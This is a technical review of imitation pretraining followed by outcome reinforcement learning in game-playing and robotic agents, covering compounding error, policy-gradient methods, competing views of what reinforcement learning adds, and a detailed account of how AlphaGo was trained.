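# Imitation pretraining followed by outcome reinforcement learning in game-playing and robotic agents

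## How a policy is cloned from demonstrations and then trained on outcomes

Imitation pretraining followed by outcome reinforcement learning trains agents that act over many steps, such as programs that play games or control robots, in two stages. The first stage trains a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. The policy learns to copy demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions by a human or another competent controller. In the second stage, the policy acts on its own, and reinforcement learning changes it according to how each attempt turns out. The Go program AlphaGo was trained this way, as are many robot controllers of 2025 and 2026. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls the pattern standard practice from robotics to language, and describes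 the second stage as critical to reaching human or superhuman performance.

The first stage, behaviour cloning, produces a cloned policy, or clone. The second stage, outcome training, is reinforcement learning on a reward that depends on how an episode ends (a win or a loss, success or failure, the time taken) and not on resemblance to the demonstrator.

### Copying the demonstrator

Cloning is ordinary supervised learning. Given a dataset $D$ of recorded states $s$ and demonstrated actions $a$, training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that maximise

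$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action. An action with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11, so training pushes the demonstrated actions up. If the policy is a plain table with one row per state, the best solution is just counting: a demonstrator who went left in 7 of 10 visits to a state yields a clone that goes left 70% of the time there. For robots with continuous controls, the loss is often a distance between the predicted and the demonstrated movement instead, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, set out for vision-language-action (VLA) models, the large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

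This sum contains no reward. A wrong move that loses the game and a wrong move that makes no difference add the same amount to the loss if the policy gave the demonstrated action the same probability in both cases. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that most failures of cloned robot policies come from a lack of fine precision, where the overall motion is right but an error of a few millimetres in the final stage ruins the task. Such a rollout (one attempt at the task, from start to end) is nearly perfect as measured by the cloning loss.

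The sum also includes only states that the demonstrator reached, so it does not measure how the policy behaves in the states it reaches on its own.

### Why small mistakes compound

A clone that slips may land in a state unlike anything in its data, where a further slip is more likely, and so on. This is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage. Let $e$ be the probability that the clone departs from the expert's action, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode, the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

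$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{expert}) + eT^2.$$

Take $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. The extra cost can then be as high as $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, which is the whole horizon, so the guarantee is uninformative. If the clone recovered from every slip immediately, it would slip about $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ time per episode, and the extra cost would be about one step. In both cases, the clone matches the expert 99% of the time on the expert's own states.

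*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the square informally by supposing that the agent fails at every step from its first slip onward. With the numbers above, 63% of episodes contain at least one slip, and the average episode has about 37 failed steps. That is well below the bound of 100, which is loose when slips are this common. The quadratic growth is easier to see when slips are rarer. At one slip in 10,000 steps, the agent fails on average at about half a step per 100-step episode and about two steps per 200-step episode, so doubling the horizon quadruples the loss.

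The bound is a worst case, and many tasks are kinder. A robot that nudges a cup can usually still grasp it; a robot that knocks the cup off the table can't. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made this precise with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A policy whose error rate is $e$ on the states it visits itself has an extra cost of at most $ueT$. When the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the growth is linear. The catch is in the condition: the error rate must hold on the policy's own states, and plain cloning controls it only on the expert's. (The remedy in that paper, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches.)

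Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, a policy cloned from a single expert trajectory does as well as the expert. But they also constructed harder tasks on which no learner avoids the $T^2$ growth, even if it can query the expert as it learns. So whether cloning breaks down over long episodes depends a good deal on the task, and the theorem alone isn't enough to determine it for any particular robot or game.

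### Training on wins and losses

Outcome training starts from the clone and repeats a loop. The current policy makes a batch of rollouts, each rollout ends with a reward $r$ (say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), and an update raises the probability of the actions in the rollouts that went well. The basic rule is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After each episode the parameters change by

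$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $b$ is a baseline, a reference level for the reward. Williams proved that the average of these updates points in a direction that increases expected reward.

The log probability in this formula is the same quantity that cloning maximises. With $b = 0$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the rule amounts to cloning the policy's own winning rollouts. The actions now come from the policy instead of the demonstrations, and losing rollouts have no effect on the update.

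A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a game turns on one decision and that the clone takes the winning action with probability $p = 0.2$. For a choice between two actions, one of the special cases that Williams works out gives

$$\Delta p = \rho\,(r - b)(y - p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the policy took the winning action and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is a learning rate, here 0.1. Start with $b = 0$. A losing rollout changes nothing. The first winning rollout moves $p$ from 0.20 to $0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, the second to 0.35 and the third to 0.42. Three wins have doubled the success rate, and collecting them takes about 11 rollouts on average.

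If the baseline is instead the current success rate, $b = 0.2$, a win from the starting point adds 0.064 and a loss adds 0.004, because a loss is evidence against the losing action. The average change per rollout is 0.016 with either baseline, but individual updates vary less with the second, so fewer rollouts are enough.

Real games have many decisions, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which of them mattered. REINFORCE makes every action in a won game more likely, including blunders, and relies on averaging over many games to separate good actions from bad ones. A value function, learned from the rollouts, helps by predicting the outcome to expect from a given state. An action's advantage is how much better it does than that prediction. If the estimated chance of winning falls from 0.6 before a move to 0.4 after it, the move has an estimated advantage of about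 −0.2, and training makes it less likely even if the agent goes on to win.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is a widely used way to discourage large policy changes based on one batch of rollouts. It compares each action's new probability with its probability under the policy that collected the batch, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In the example, one round of PPO stops rewarding increases beyond $p = 0.24$. The next round collects fresh rollouts and can reward increases up to 0.288. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The clipped version scored 0.82, while the same method without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39, pulled down by one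 task on which it ended up worse than random.

Clipping limits the speed of change per round. It does nothing to stop the policy from drifting a long way from the clone over thousands of rounds, and for this many systems add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s)}$$

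is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Training then maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity. (Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but theirs measured distance from the previous round's policy, so it was another speed limit.) In the one-decision game the best policy under the penalty takes the winning action with odds $e^{1/\beta}$ times those of the clone, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. At $\beta = 1$ that gives about 40%, at $\beta = 0.5$ about 65%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ over 99.9%.

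The main reason to restrain the policy's pursuit of wins is that early outcome training can ruin the clone before improving it. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that reinforcement learning usually begins with heavy random exploration, which can quickly leave a cloned policy no better than a random one. An extra cloning loss on the demonstrations can serve as the anchor instead, with a similar effect. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), a study of VLA models that practise in simulation, removing such an anchor lowered the success rate by 10–13%, and making it too strong also lowered the rate slightly.

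Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, noted that keeping the cloning loss throughout training prevents a policy from getting much better than its demonstrator, which is a problem when the demonstrations are poor. They applied the loss only where a learned value estimate rated the demonstrator's action above the policy's own.

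### Why a random start fails when success is rare

Everything in the previous section depends on some rollouts succeeding. In the one-decision game with $b = 0$, a policy that starts at $p = 0.0001$ instead of 0.2 makes about 10,000 rollouts before its first update. A baseline doesn't help, because once it has settled at zero, another zero reward produces no update. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a study of language models, states that zero rewards yield zero gradients, so the parameters do not change.

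Random exploration rarely succeeds at long tasks. If a reward requires $N$ correct actions in a row and a random policy gets each one right half the time, finding the reward takes on the order of $2^N$ steps on average. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. To reach the first reward, a key, the player must climb down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder. Uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Robots have the same problem with simpler goals. Nair and colleagues trained a simulated arm to lift a block to a point in the air, but random movements almost never grasp a block. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations failed completely, while their method solved the task with 100 human demonstrations.

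Starting from a clone makes early success more likely, and outcome training only needs the clone to succeed occasionally. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how often cloned VLA models succeeded on simulated tasks. On average, they succeeded on 33% of single tries, and at least one of 32 tries succeeded 92% of the time. On stacking cubes, the worst task mentioned, those rates were 2% and 50%. Chance alone would produce about the same increase over 32 independent tries, so it isn't evidence of hidden skill. But a 2% success rate is enough for outcome training, because it yields a reward about every 50 rollouts.

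Direct comparisons mostly support cloning before reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two cloned policies with reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy cloned from both simulated and real demonstrations improved efficiently, while the one cloned only from real demonstrations was still close to useless after more than three million steps, so a clone helps only if it has some competence in the setting where it practices. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) tested software agents on long tasks in four settings. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the initial model added 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points, and cloning successful trajectories first added another 1.5 to 8.5 points. The algorithm uses the average reward of a group of rollouts as its baseline, so a group in which every rollout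 fails contributes nothing to training.

Liu and colleagues found a milder effect. A VLA model warmed up on 140 demonstrations before PPO converged in roughly half as many steps as one without the warm-up, but both eventually reached about the same level. This is a limited test of cloning because the model without the warm-up had already trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations. Still, the result suggests that once success is no longer rare, extra cloning mainly speeds up training.

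How much a clone helps also depends on which actions it leaves possible. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that a clone has coverage $\gamma$ if, in every state, it gives each action at least $\gamma$ times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. Such a clone may need $1/\gamma$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to try one of the demonstrator's actions. Plain cloning can fail to provide coverage. Suppose the demonstrator uses a crucial action 5% of the time in some state, and the data contain 20 visits to that state. There is a 36% chance that the action never appears in the data. A clone that copies the observed frequencies would then give it probability zero and never try it, however long it practiced. A neural network would give the action a nonzero probability, but it may still be tiny. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose spreading the clone's probabilities more widely in states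 where the data are thin and copying the demonstrator closely where they are plentiful. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), a theoretical paper on language models, gives the related result that a learner can do without coverage if only the amount of data matters, but not if the computation must stay manageable.

Demonstrations can also help an agent explore without any cloning. Salimans and Chen started their agent's episodes from states near the end of one recorded game, one step from a reward, and moved the starting point back as the agent improved. In a toy problem, this cut the search from exponential to quadratic in the number of steps.

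### Three kinds of gain

"Better than the clone" can mean several things, and they come apart in practice.

The simplest change from outcome training is that the agent succeeds more often at the task it was shown, while doing it in much the same way. The one-decision game shows only this change, since the cloned policy already chose the winning action some of the time.

Training on outcomes can also produce faster or stronger play than the demonstrator's, but this depends heavily on the choice of reward. If every success earns 1 and every failure earns 0, a clumsy success earns as much as a quick one. *Where Success Breaks* gives this as the reason that such a reward trained its robots unreliably. Many methods therefore favor quicker successes by multiplying the reward by a discount factor for each step that passes. With a factor of 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and a success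 after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

Outcome training also gives the policy a chance to learn recovery, meaning a return to a successful course after a mistake or disturbance within the same rollout. Cloning lacks this chance because only outcome training uses rollouts that pass through the states the policy's own mistakes lead to. If some of those rollouts still succeed, the update strengthens the actions that brought them back. If none do, the policy faces the exploration problem again, from the middle of the task.

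A higher success rate is weak evidence that an agent has learned to recover from mistakes. The agent in the earlier example, which can never recover from a slip, completes 37% of its 100-step episodes without one when its slip rate is 1% per step. At a slip rate of 0.1%, it completes 90%, even though it still cannot recover. To see recovery, researchers have to disturb the agent, as Liu and colleagues did by moving the object mid-episode, or follow it after a mistake.

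Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration, and took about 12 minutes of play instead of 15. It did this partly by using a reappearing key that the two researchers hadn't known about. But its average score fell to 10,000 when they made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

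## Four views of what outcome training adds

Researchers disagree about what outcome training adds. On the teaching view, wins and losses give an agent competence it could not get by copying. On the selection view, outcomes mostly pick out behaviour the clone could already produce. On the data view, the clone fails because demonstrations are missing, and people can fix most of its failures by supplying the right ones. On the shortcut view, demonstrations only save time, and an agent with enough practice would do as well or better without them. Many people hold more than one of these views. David Silver, the first author of the main AlphaGo papers, has argued for both the teaching view and the shortcut view.

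### Outcomes teach what copying cannot

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) write in the original AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, that reinforcement learning moves the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The two goals can lead to different corrections. Suppose a Go policy trained to imitate humans has two flaws and the capacity to fix only one. In every game it mispredicts which of two equally good opening moves a human would choose, and in one game in ten it misses a capture that decides the result. If imitation training penalizes every misprediction equally, it fixes the opening error, which is ten times as frequent. Outcome training fixes the missed capture, because the opening error never loses a game.

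The second part of the argument concerns the states an agent learns from. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, says VLA models struggle when they learn only by imitation because their errors compound. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, points out that a reward scores the states the policy actually reaches, so the policy can learn from its own failures, even in states no human has demonstrated.

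Holders of this view also say that imitation has a ceiling. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) write in *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence's paper on robots that improve with practice, that cloned policies can at best perform as well as their data. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FORCE*, call this the "imitation ceiling" and support it with the quadratic error growth that Rajaraman and colleagues proved. That theorem doesn't quite support the point, because it concerns how far a clone falls short of its expert and doesn't address how good the expert is.

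A clone can also outperform its demonstrators. If many demonstrators each find the best move 60% of the time and scatter their errors over the alternatives, a clone that always plays its most probable move finds the best one every time. But this doesn't remove habits that all the demonstrators share, such as moving slowly because a robot arm is awkward to steer by remote control.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broadest case for learning from experience. They accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that human data doesn't contain undiscovered theorems or technologies, and that any fixed procedure for generating data falls behind as the agent improves. The agent's own experience keeps pace because a stronger policy reaches harder situations.

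Silver and Sutton want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure an action's consequences. If an expert instead rates the action before seeing what it leads to, they argue, the agent can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good, rather than rating the recipe. By that standard, a person who watches a robot and records whether it finished the job is giving a grounded reward, and a win or loss under the rules of Go is one too.

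### Outcomes select from what the clone already does

Outcome training raises the probability of actions that the policy itself took, so an action it never tries gets no direct credit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a study of language models trained on mathematics and code problems whose answers a program can check. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, the versions before reinforcement learning. Their main evidence is that the base models overtake the trained ones on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when k is large.

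Yue and colleagues therefore treat the base model's ability as an upper bound, and reinforcement learning as a way to get closer to that bound on the first try. Six popular algorithms all fell well short of it. They found that distillation, in which a model copies the outputs of a stronger one, can add new reasoning patterns. On this view, copying adds new behaviour and outcome training filters it, which is the reverse of the teaching view.

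*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also supports the selection view. It describes a way to sample from a base language model that, without further training, nearly matches reinforcement learning on single attempts. The method favours whole answers that already have a high probability under the model. For example, if one answer has a probability of 60% and another 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 84% and 16%. The method uses no reward, so the ability must have been in the base model.

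Selection may also have a drawback, since a language model can lose alternative solutions during outcome training. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines whether the model stops starting these solutions or loses the ability to finish them. It found mostly the former, since the model could sometimes still complete an alternative solution when given its opening.

Whether outcome training adds new behaviour depends on what "already present" means. A typical neural network policy gives every available action some probability, however tiny. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis in which reinforcement learning materially changed fewer than 3% of a model's word choices, and always promoted an option from the base model's top five. But a sequence of likely actions can still be very unlikely as a whole, because their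 probabilities multiply. If a task needs 30 correct actions in a row and the clone chooses each one 20% of the time, it completes the sequence about once in $10^{21}$ attempts. A policy that chooses each one 99% of the time succeeds on 74% of attempts. Outcome training could not turn the first policy into the second with a single reward at the end. It could if partial successes were also rewarded, or if opponents were weak enough to lose to a partly trained policy. I'd call the resulting behaviour new, even though the clone already chose each action in it some of the time.

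*The Invisible Leash* (2025) offers a more usable test, which is whether the chance of a correct answer rises from negligible to above a stated threshold. Yue and colleagues don't present their results as a general law. They contrast them with reinforcement learning in Atari games and Go, where agents often discover new strategies, and call for better exploration and longer interaction with an environment.

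For robots, the usual argument is that a clone limits outcome training if its behaviour is too narrow. *TMRL* (2026) argues that behaviour cloning produces action distributions that leave too little room to explore. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved a version of this by constructing two tasks and a demonstrator for which a small dataset is likely to miss something essential. With fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's expected reward. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, that means fewer than 50 demonstrations.

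Both robotics papers treat this as a fault in pretraining that better pretraining can fix. *TMRL* adds noise to the policy's inputs during cloning so that the policy learns behaviour ranging from precise imitation to broad variation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts where in that range the policy acts. Neither paper treats the cloned policy as an upper bound.

### The deficit is in the data

The data view shares Physical Intelligence's diagnosis, that a clone fails because its data lack the states its mistakes lead to, but offers a different remedy. A person can demonstrate what to do from those states. This is the idea behind DAgger, which needs no reward. It aims for a low error rate on the states the learner itself reaches, which is the condition in Ross and colleagues' linear bound.

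I think the best argument for corrections is how much information they give the learner. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit per rollout and doesn't locate the mistake. A person who takes over a robot for ten seconds, at ten actions per second, supplies 100 labelled actions at the point where the policy went wrong. In *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that move around and handle objects, 100 corrective trajectories raised success rates about twice as much as 100 extra ordinary demonstrations. The study had no reinforcement learning arm, so it doesn't show whether training on outcomes would have worked even better.

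Other defenders of cloning put more weight on scale. The essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues that data was what robotics lacked, and gives more credit to tools that made collection easy than to Diffusion Policy, an admired advance in imitation learning. With Diffusion Policy, researchers still had to guide a heavy $30,000 arm by hand, which could not have produced much data. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* puts the largest pooled robot datasets at about a million episodes. Video of people is plentiful, but it records no robot actions. A defender of cloning can therefore fairly reply that nobody has yet tried it on robots at close to the scale used for language models.

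The quality of demonstrations also matters, because cloning gives each one equal weight. According to the same review, a small, consistent set often works better than a larger one that mixes different operators' strategies. The data view overlaps with outcome training here, since a researcher who discards failed demonstrations before cloning is already using an outcome signal, though not one from the policy's own rollouts.

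Corrections require a skilled person's time for each task, and a robot can't learn from them how to do something that no available human does well. This weakness matters less if the aim is a robot that works about as well as a careful operator.

### Demonstrations are a shortcut

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone and beat the versions of AlphaGo that had used human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data may "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it.

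In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, but in the long run progress plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up computation through search and learning instead. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Applying this to demonstrations takes an extra step, because most of Sutton's examples concern knowledge that researchers wrote in by hand, such as facts about phonemes or edge detectors for images. Learning from a huge collection of recordings is a general method that uses a lot of computation, and Sutton praises this approach in speech recognition. Still, he wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a clone is clearly the second kind.

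The 2025 essay with Silver goes further, arguing that an agent that only imitates human reasoning cannot move past it by testing it against the world, as people did. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics.

Demonstrations can hold an agent back even after it starts learning from outcomes. If people avoid the best action, a clone can be a worse starting point than random play. In the one-decision game from earlier, suppose humans almost never choose the winning action, so the clone gives it a probability of 0.001. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy still chooses it only 0.7% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, that rises to 96%. With no penalty, starting from the clone only delays learning, because the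 clone needs about 1,000 rollouts to find its first win, while random play needs about two.

The shortcut view holds only if practice is plentiful and the reward is exact, and most tasks don't meet both conditions. Go does, but physical robots often meet neither. Silver and Sutton themselves say that the earlier generation of reinforcement learning agents did not move from simulated problems with precise rewards to open-ended real ones.

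Silver now plans to build an agent that will learn everything from its own experience. Huang and Lin describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investment firm Sequoia's announcement that it is backing his new company: "No pre-training. No imitation." Because this is an investor's description of a plan, it is evidence of little more than that serious people hold the view.

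### Imitation at scale, then practice in simulation

In the November 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder also cites the bitter lesson, but as a reason to scale up imitation, whereas on the shortcut view it should be dropped.

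Much of the argument rests on how imitation affected language models. A model trained to copy text learns to guess confidently when it lacks the answer, because a confident guess looks more like the right answer than "I don't know" does. Imitation is also purely observational, so it never forces a model to learn cause and effect. Early chat models would treat their own wrong answers as evidence in later turns. In Vedder's account, reinforcement learning mostly removed these faults through "outcome-based natural selection". Models that couldn't abandon a false claim scored worse, so nobody had to grade the individual reasoning steps. This applies the teaching view's explanation of recovery in robots to language models.

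Vedder expects imitation followed by corrections to fall short for robots as well, and calls it "untenable" for people to correct a model on every new task. Vedder proposes building conventional simulations of real scenes, training the policy in them, and returning it to the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) explains that failures on physical hardware are slow to identify and costly to recover from, while one physical task can become many controllable virtual ones. World Labs develops such simulations, so it has an interest in their adoption.

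The simulator is the weak point because outcome training strengthens whatever succeeds there, including tricks that depend on the simulator getting friction or contact wrong. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in this route, but presents making reinforcement learning work for robots as an unsolved problem.

### Where the views are compatible

The teaching and selection views conflict less than they seem to. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports a rough consensus that the effect depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Reinforcement learning sharpens the model's choices on tasks it can already do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its competence. Some of the disagreement is also over what counts as being able to do a task. If a robot goes from stacking cubes 2% of the time to 98%, the selection view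 is right that the clone could already stack cubes, but the clone failed too often to be useful.

Corrections and outcomes work together in practice. Amin and colleagues train on demonstrations, human corrections and the policy's own rollouts, and keep the new policy near a reference policy. Such a system's success can't settle the dispute between the teaching and data views unless someone removes the components one at a time.

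The selection and shortcut views both hold that a clone can restrict what outcome training finds. The remedy is to broaden the clone on the selection view and to do without it on the shortcut view. AlphaGo Zero is a problem for the strongest form of the selection view, because it started from a randomly initialised policy, which gives every legal move some probability and so "already contains" all of Go. If learning from that start counts as selection, then any outcome training does. The selection view makes more sense as a claim about what training can reach with a realistic number of rollouts.

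The data and shortcut views are the hardest to reconcile in a single domain, but each could be right in some domains. Human corrections may be all a kitchen robot needs to match a careful person, but they are a poor way to train a program to beat every human at Go.

Few of these writers address all four of the questions below directly, so some entries are what their arguments imply.

| View | Is human data needed? | Where does recovery come from? | Is the behaviour new? | Can the agent pass its demonstrators? |
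|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Useful as a start, especially when success is rare | Rewards in states that the policy's own mistakes lead to | Often, if the task allows something better than the demonstrations | Yes, if the reward measures real consequences |
| Selection | Yes, or some other source of a policy that sometimes succeeds | Recoveries that the clone already makes occasionally | Mostly no; existing behaviour becomes more frequent | In reliability, yes; in range, no |
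| Data | Yes, especially from states where the policy fails | Corrective demonstrations | No; people supplied it | Slightly, by being more consistent |
| Shortcut | No, given enough practice and a clear reward | Practice from the agent's own mistakes, with no human examples | Yes, and more so without human habits to unlearn | There need be none; the agent can pass human experts, and go further than one that began by copying them |

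## AlphaGo: training on wins after imitating human Go players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. A position typically offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every continuation. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

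In the 2016 measurements, outcome training made AlphaGo's policy stronger, but the program's search took its move suggestions from the clone, the network trained to imitate human players. Outcome training contributed mainly through a second network, which learned to judge positions. These results support a narrower claim than Google's announcement post, *AlphaGo*, which says the aim was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them", and that the program learned to do this by discovering strategies in games against itself.

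### Three weeks of copying

Silver and colleagues trained the clone on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the Go website KGS, played by strong players ranked 6 to 9 dan (dan are the advanced grades). Training took around three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On positions held back for testing, the best version predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time. That is a good score, because many positions have several good moves. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) gave a similar test to a 6-dan player, who scored 52%, give or take about 6 points.

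The network that AlphaGo used in matches was smaller and predicted 55.4% of human moves. The version that predicted 57.0% averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made it 11 times slower. It beat the match network in 69% of games without search, but in only 5% when both used search with the same thinking time.

Better copying makes for much stronger play. When Maddison and colleagues went from 3 layers to 12, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 55.2%, and the share of games won against GnuGo, an older program, rose from 62% to 97%. They also told the network the rank of the player it was copying, so that they could later ask it for the moves of a stronger or weaker player. Against a fixed opponent it won 49% of games when they asked for 1-dan moves and 68% when they asked for 9-dan moves. (Ranks come from wins and losses, so a little outcome information had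 already entered the cloning stage.)

### One day of playing to win

For the second stage, Silver and colleagues started from a copy of the clone and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it wouldn't specialise in beating its latest version. They added the current version to the pool of opponents every 500 batches of games. The policy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end of the game. They updated it with REINFORCE. Because a loss counted −1 instead of 0, the policy learned from lost games as well as won ones. They did not penalise it for moving away from the clone.

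Training ran for 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, eight times as many as the human dataset contained. Yet it took one day on 50 GPUs, about a twentieth of the time spent on cloning.

The resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the clone. The Elo scale turns such win rates into rating differences: a player who wins a fraction $w$ of games is ahead by

$$400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

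points. At $w = 0.8$ this gives $400\log_{10}4$, or about 240 points. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur dan rank, so the day's training was worth about one rank, or slightly more.

Some of that gain may reflect steadier play rather than better judgement. In these games the outcome-trained policy sampled each move from its probabilities, and the clone presumably did the same. Suppose a policy gives losing blunders a total probability of 2% at every turn. Over 75 of its own moves, it avoids them all in only 22% of games. If training cuts the 2% to 0.2%, it avoids them all in 86% of games, even if its most probable move in every position stays the same. The clone could get much of this benefit without further training by always playing its most probable move. Silver and colleagues report no match in which both networks played this way, so the selection view could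 still explain the 80% win rate.

The best-known result is against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The outcome-trained policy beat it in 85% of games without any search. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11% scored by the supervised network of Maddison and colleagues. Outcome training explains only part of the difference, because that network was a different and weaker clone than AlphaGo's own. The two scores are about 660 Elo points apart, while outcome training put AlphaGo's policy only about 240 points ahead of AlphaGo's own clone. In a separate tournament, that clone won 55% of its games without search against Pachi at 400,000 simulations per move, four times as many as in the 85% test.

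Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, closed most of the 660-point gap with imitation alone. They trained a network to predict the next three moves instead of one, switched from amateur to professional games, and tuned the learning rate. The network won 72.6% of games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations. This win rate corresponds to a gain of about 530 points, but the comparison is approximate because they used a newer release of Pachi. Their network predicted the next move only about two percentage points more accurately than the network of Maddison and colleagues.

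This is good evidence for the data view, at least up to strong amateur play. But better imitation can be combined with outcome training, and Tian and Zhu didn't train their network on wins, so we can't tell from their result whether a better clone would have gained another 240 points from that training, or fewer because it had less left to learn.

### Learning to judge positions

A program that looks ahead needs a way to evaluate the positions it reaches. AlphaGo's value network takes a position and returns a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

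Silver and colleagues tried training a network on positions from human games, each labelled with the game's winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position. The 29.4 million positions came with only 160,000 separate results, or about 184 positions per result.

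DeepMind reduced overfitting in AlphaGo's value network, which predicts a game's result from a position, by training it on one position from each of over 30 million self-play games. In each game, the policy trained to imitate human players made the moves up to a randomly chosen point. One move was then picked at random from all the legal ones, and the outcome-trained policy played both sides to the end. The position just after the random move went into the dataset, labelled with the result. After a week of training, the network's error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new positions, a gap of under 0.01, down from 0.18.

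Silver and colleagues used the random move to make the positions more diverse. It probably also gave the network training data that is rare in expert games. Most random moves in Go are bad, so the network learned from millions of positions that follow a blunder, together with how the game then went under strong play.

The win and loss labels also depended on which policy finished the game. In AlphaGo's search, a value network based on the outcome-trained policy's games worked better than one based on the clone's. That makes sense, because if the clone often loses winning endgames, good positions in its games will be labeled as bad. The value network was also nearly as accurate as having the outcome-trained policy play out each position many times, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

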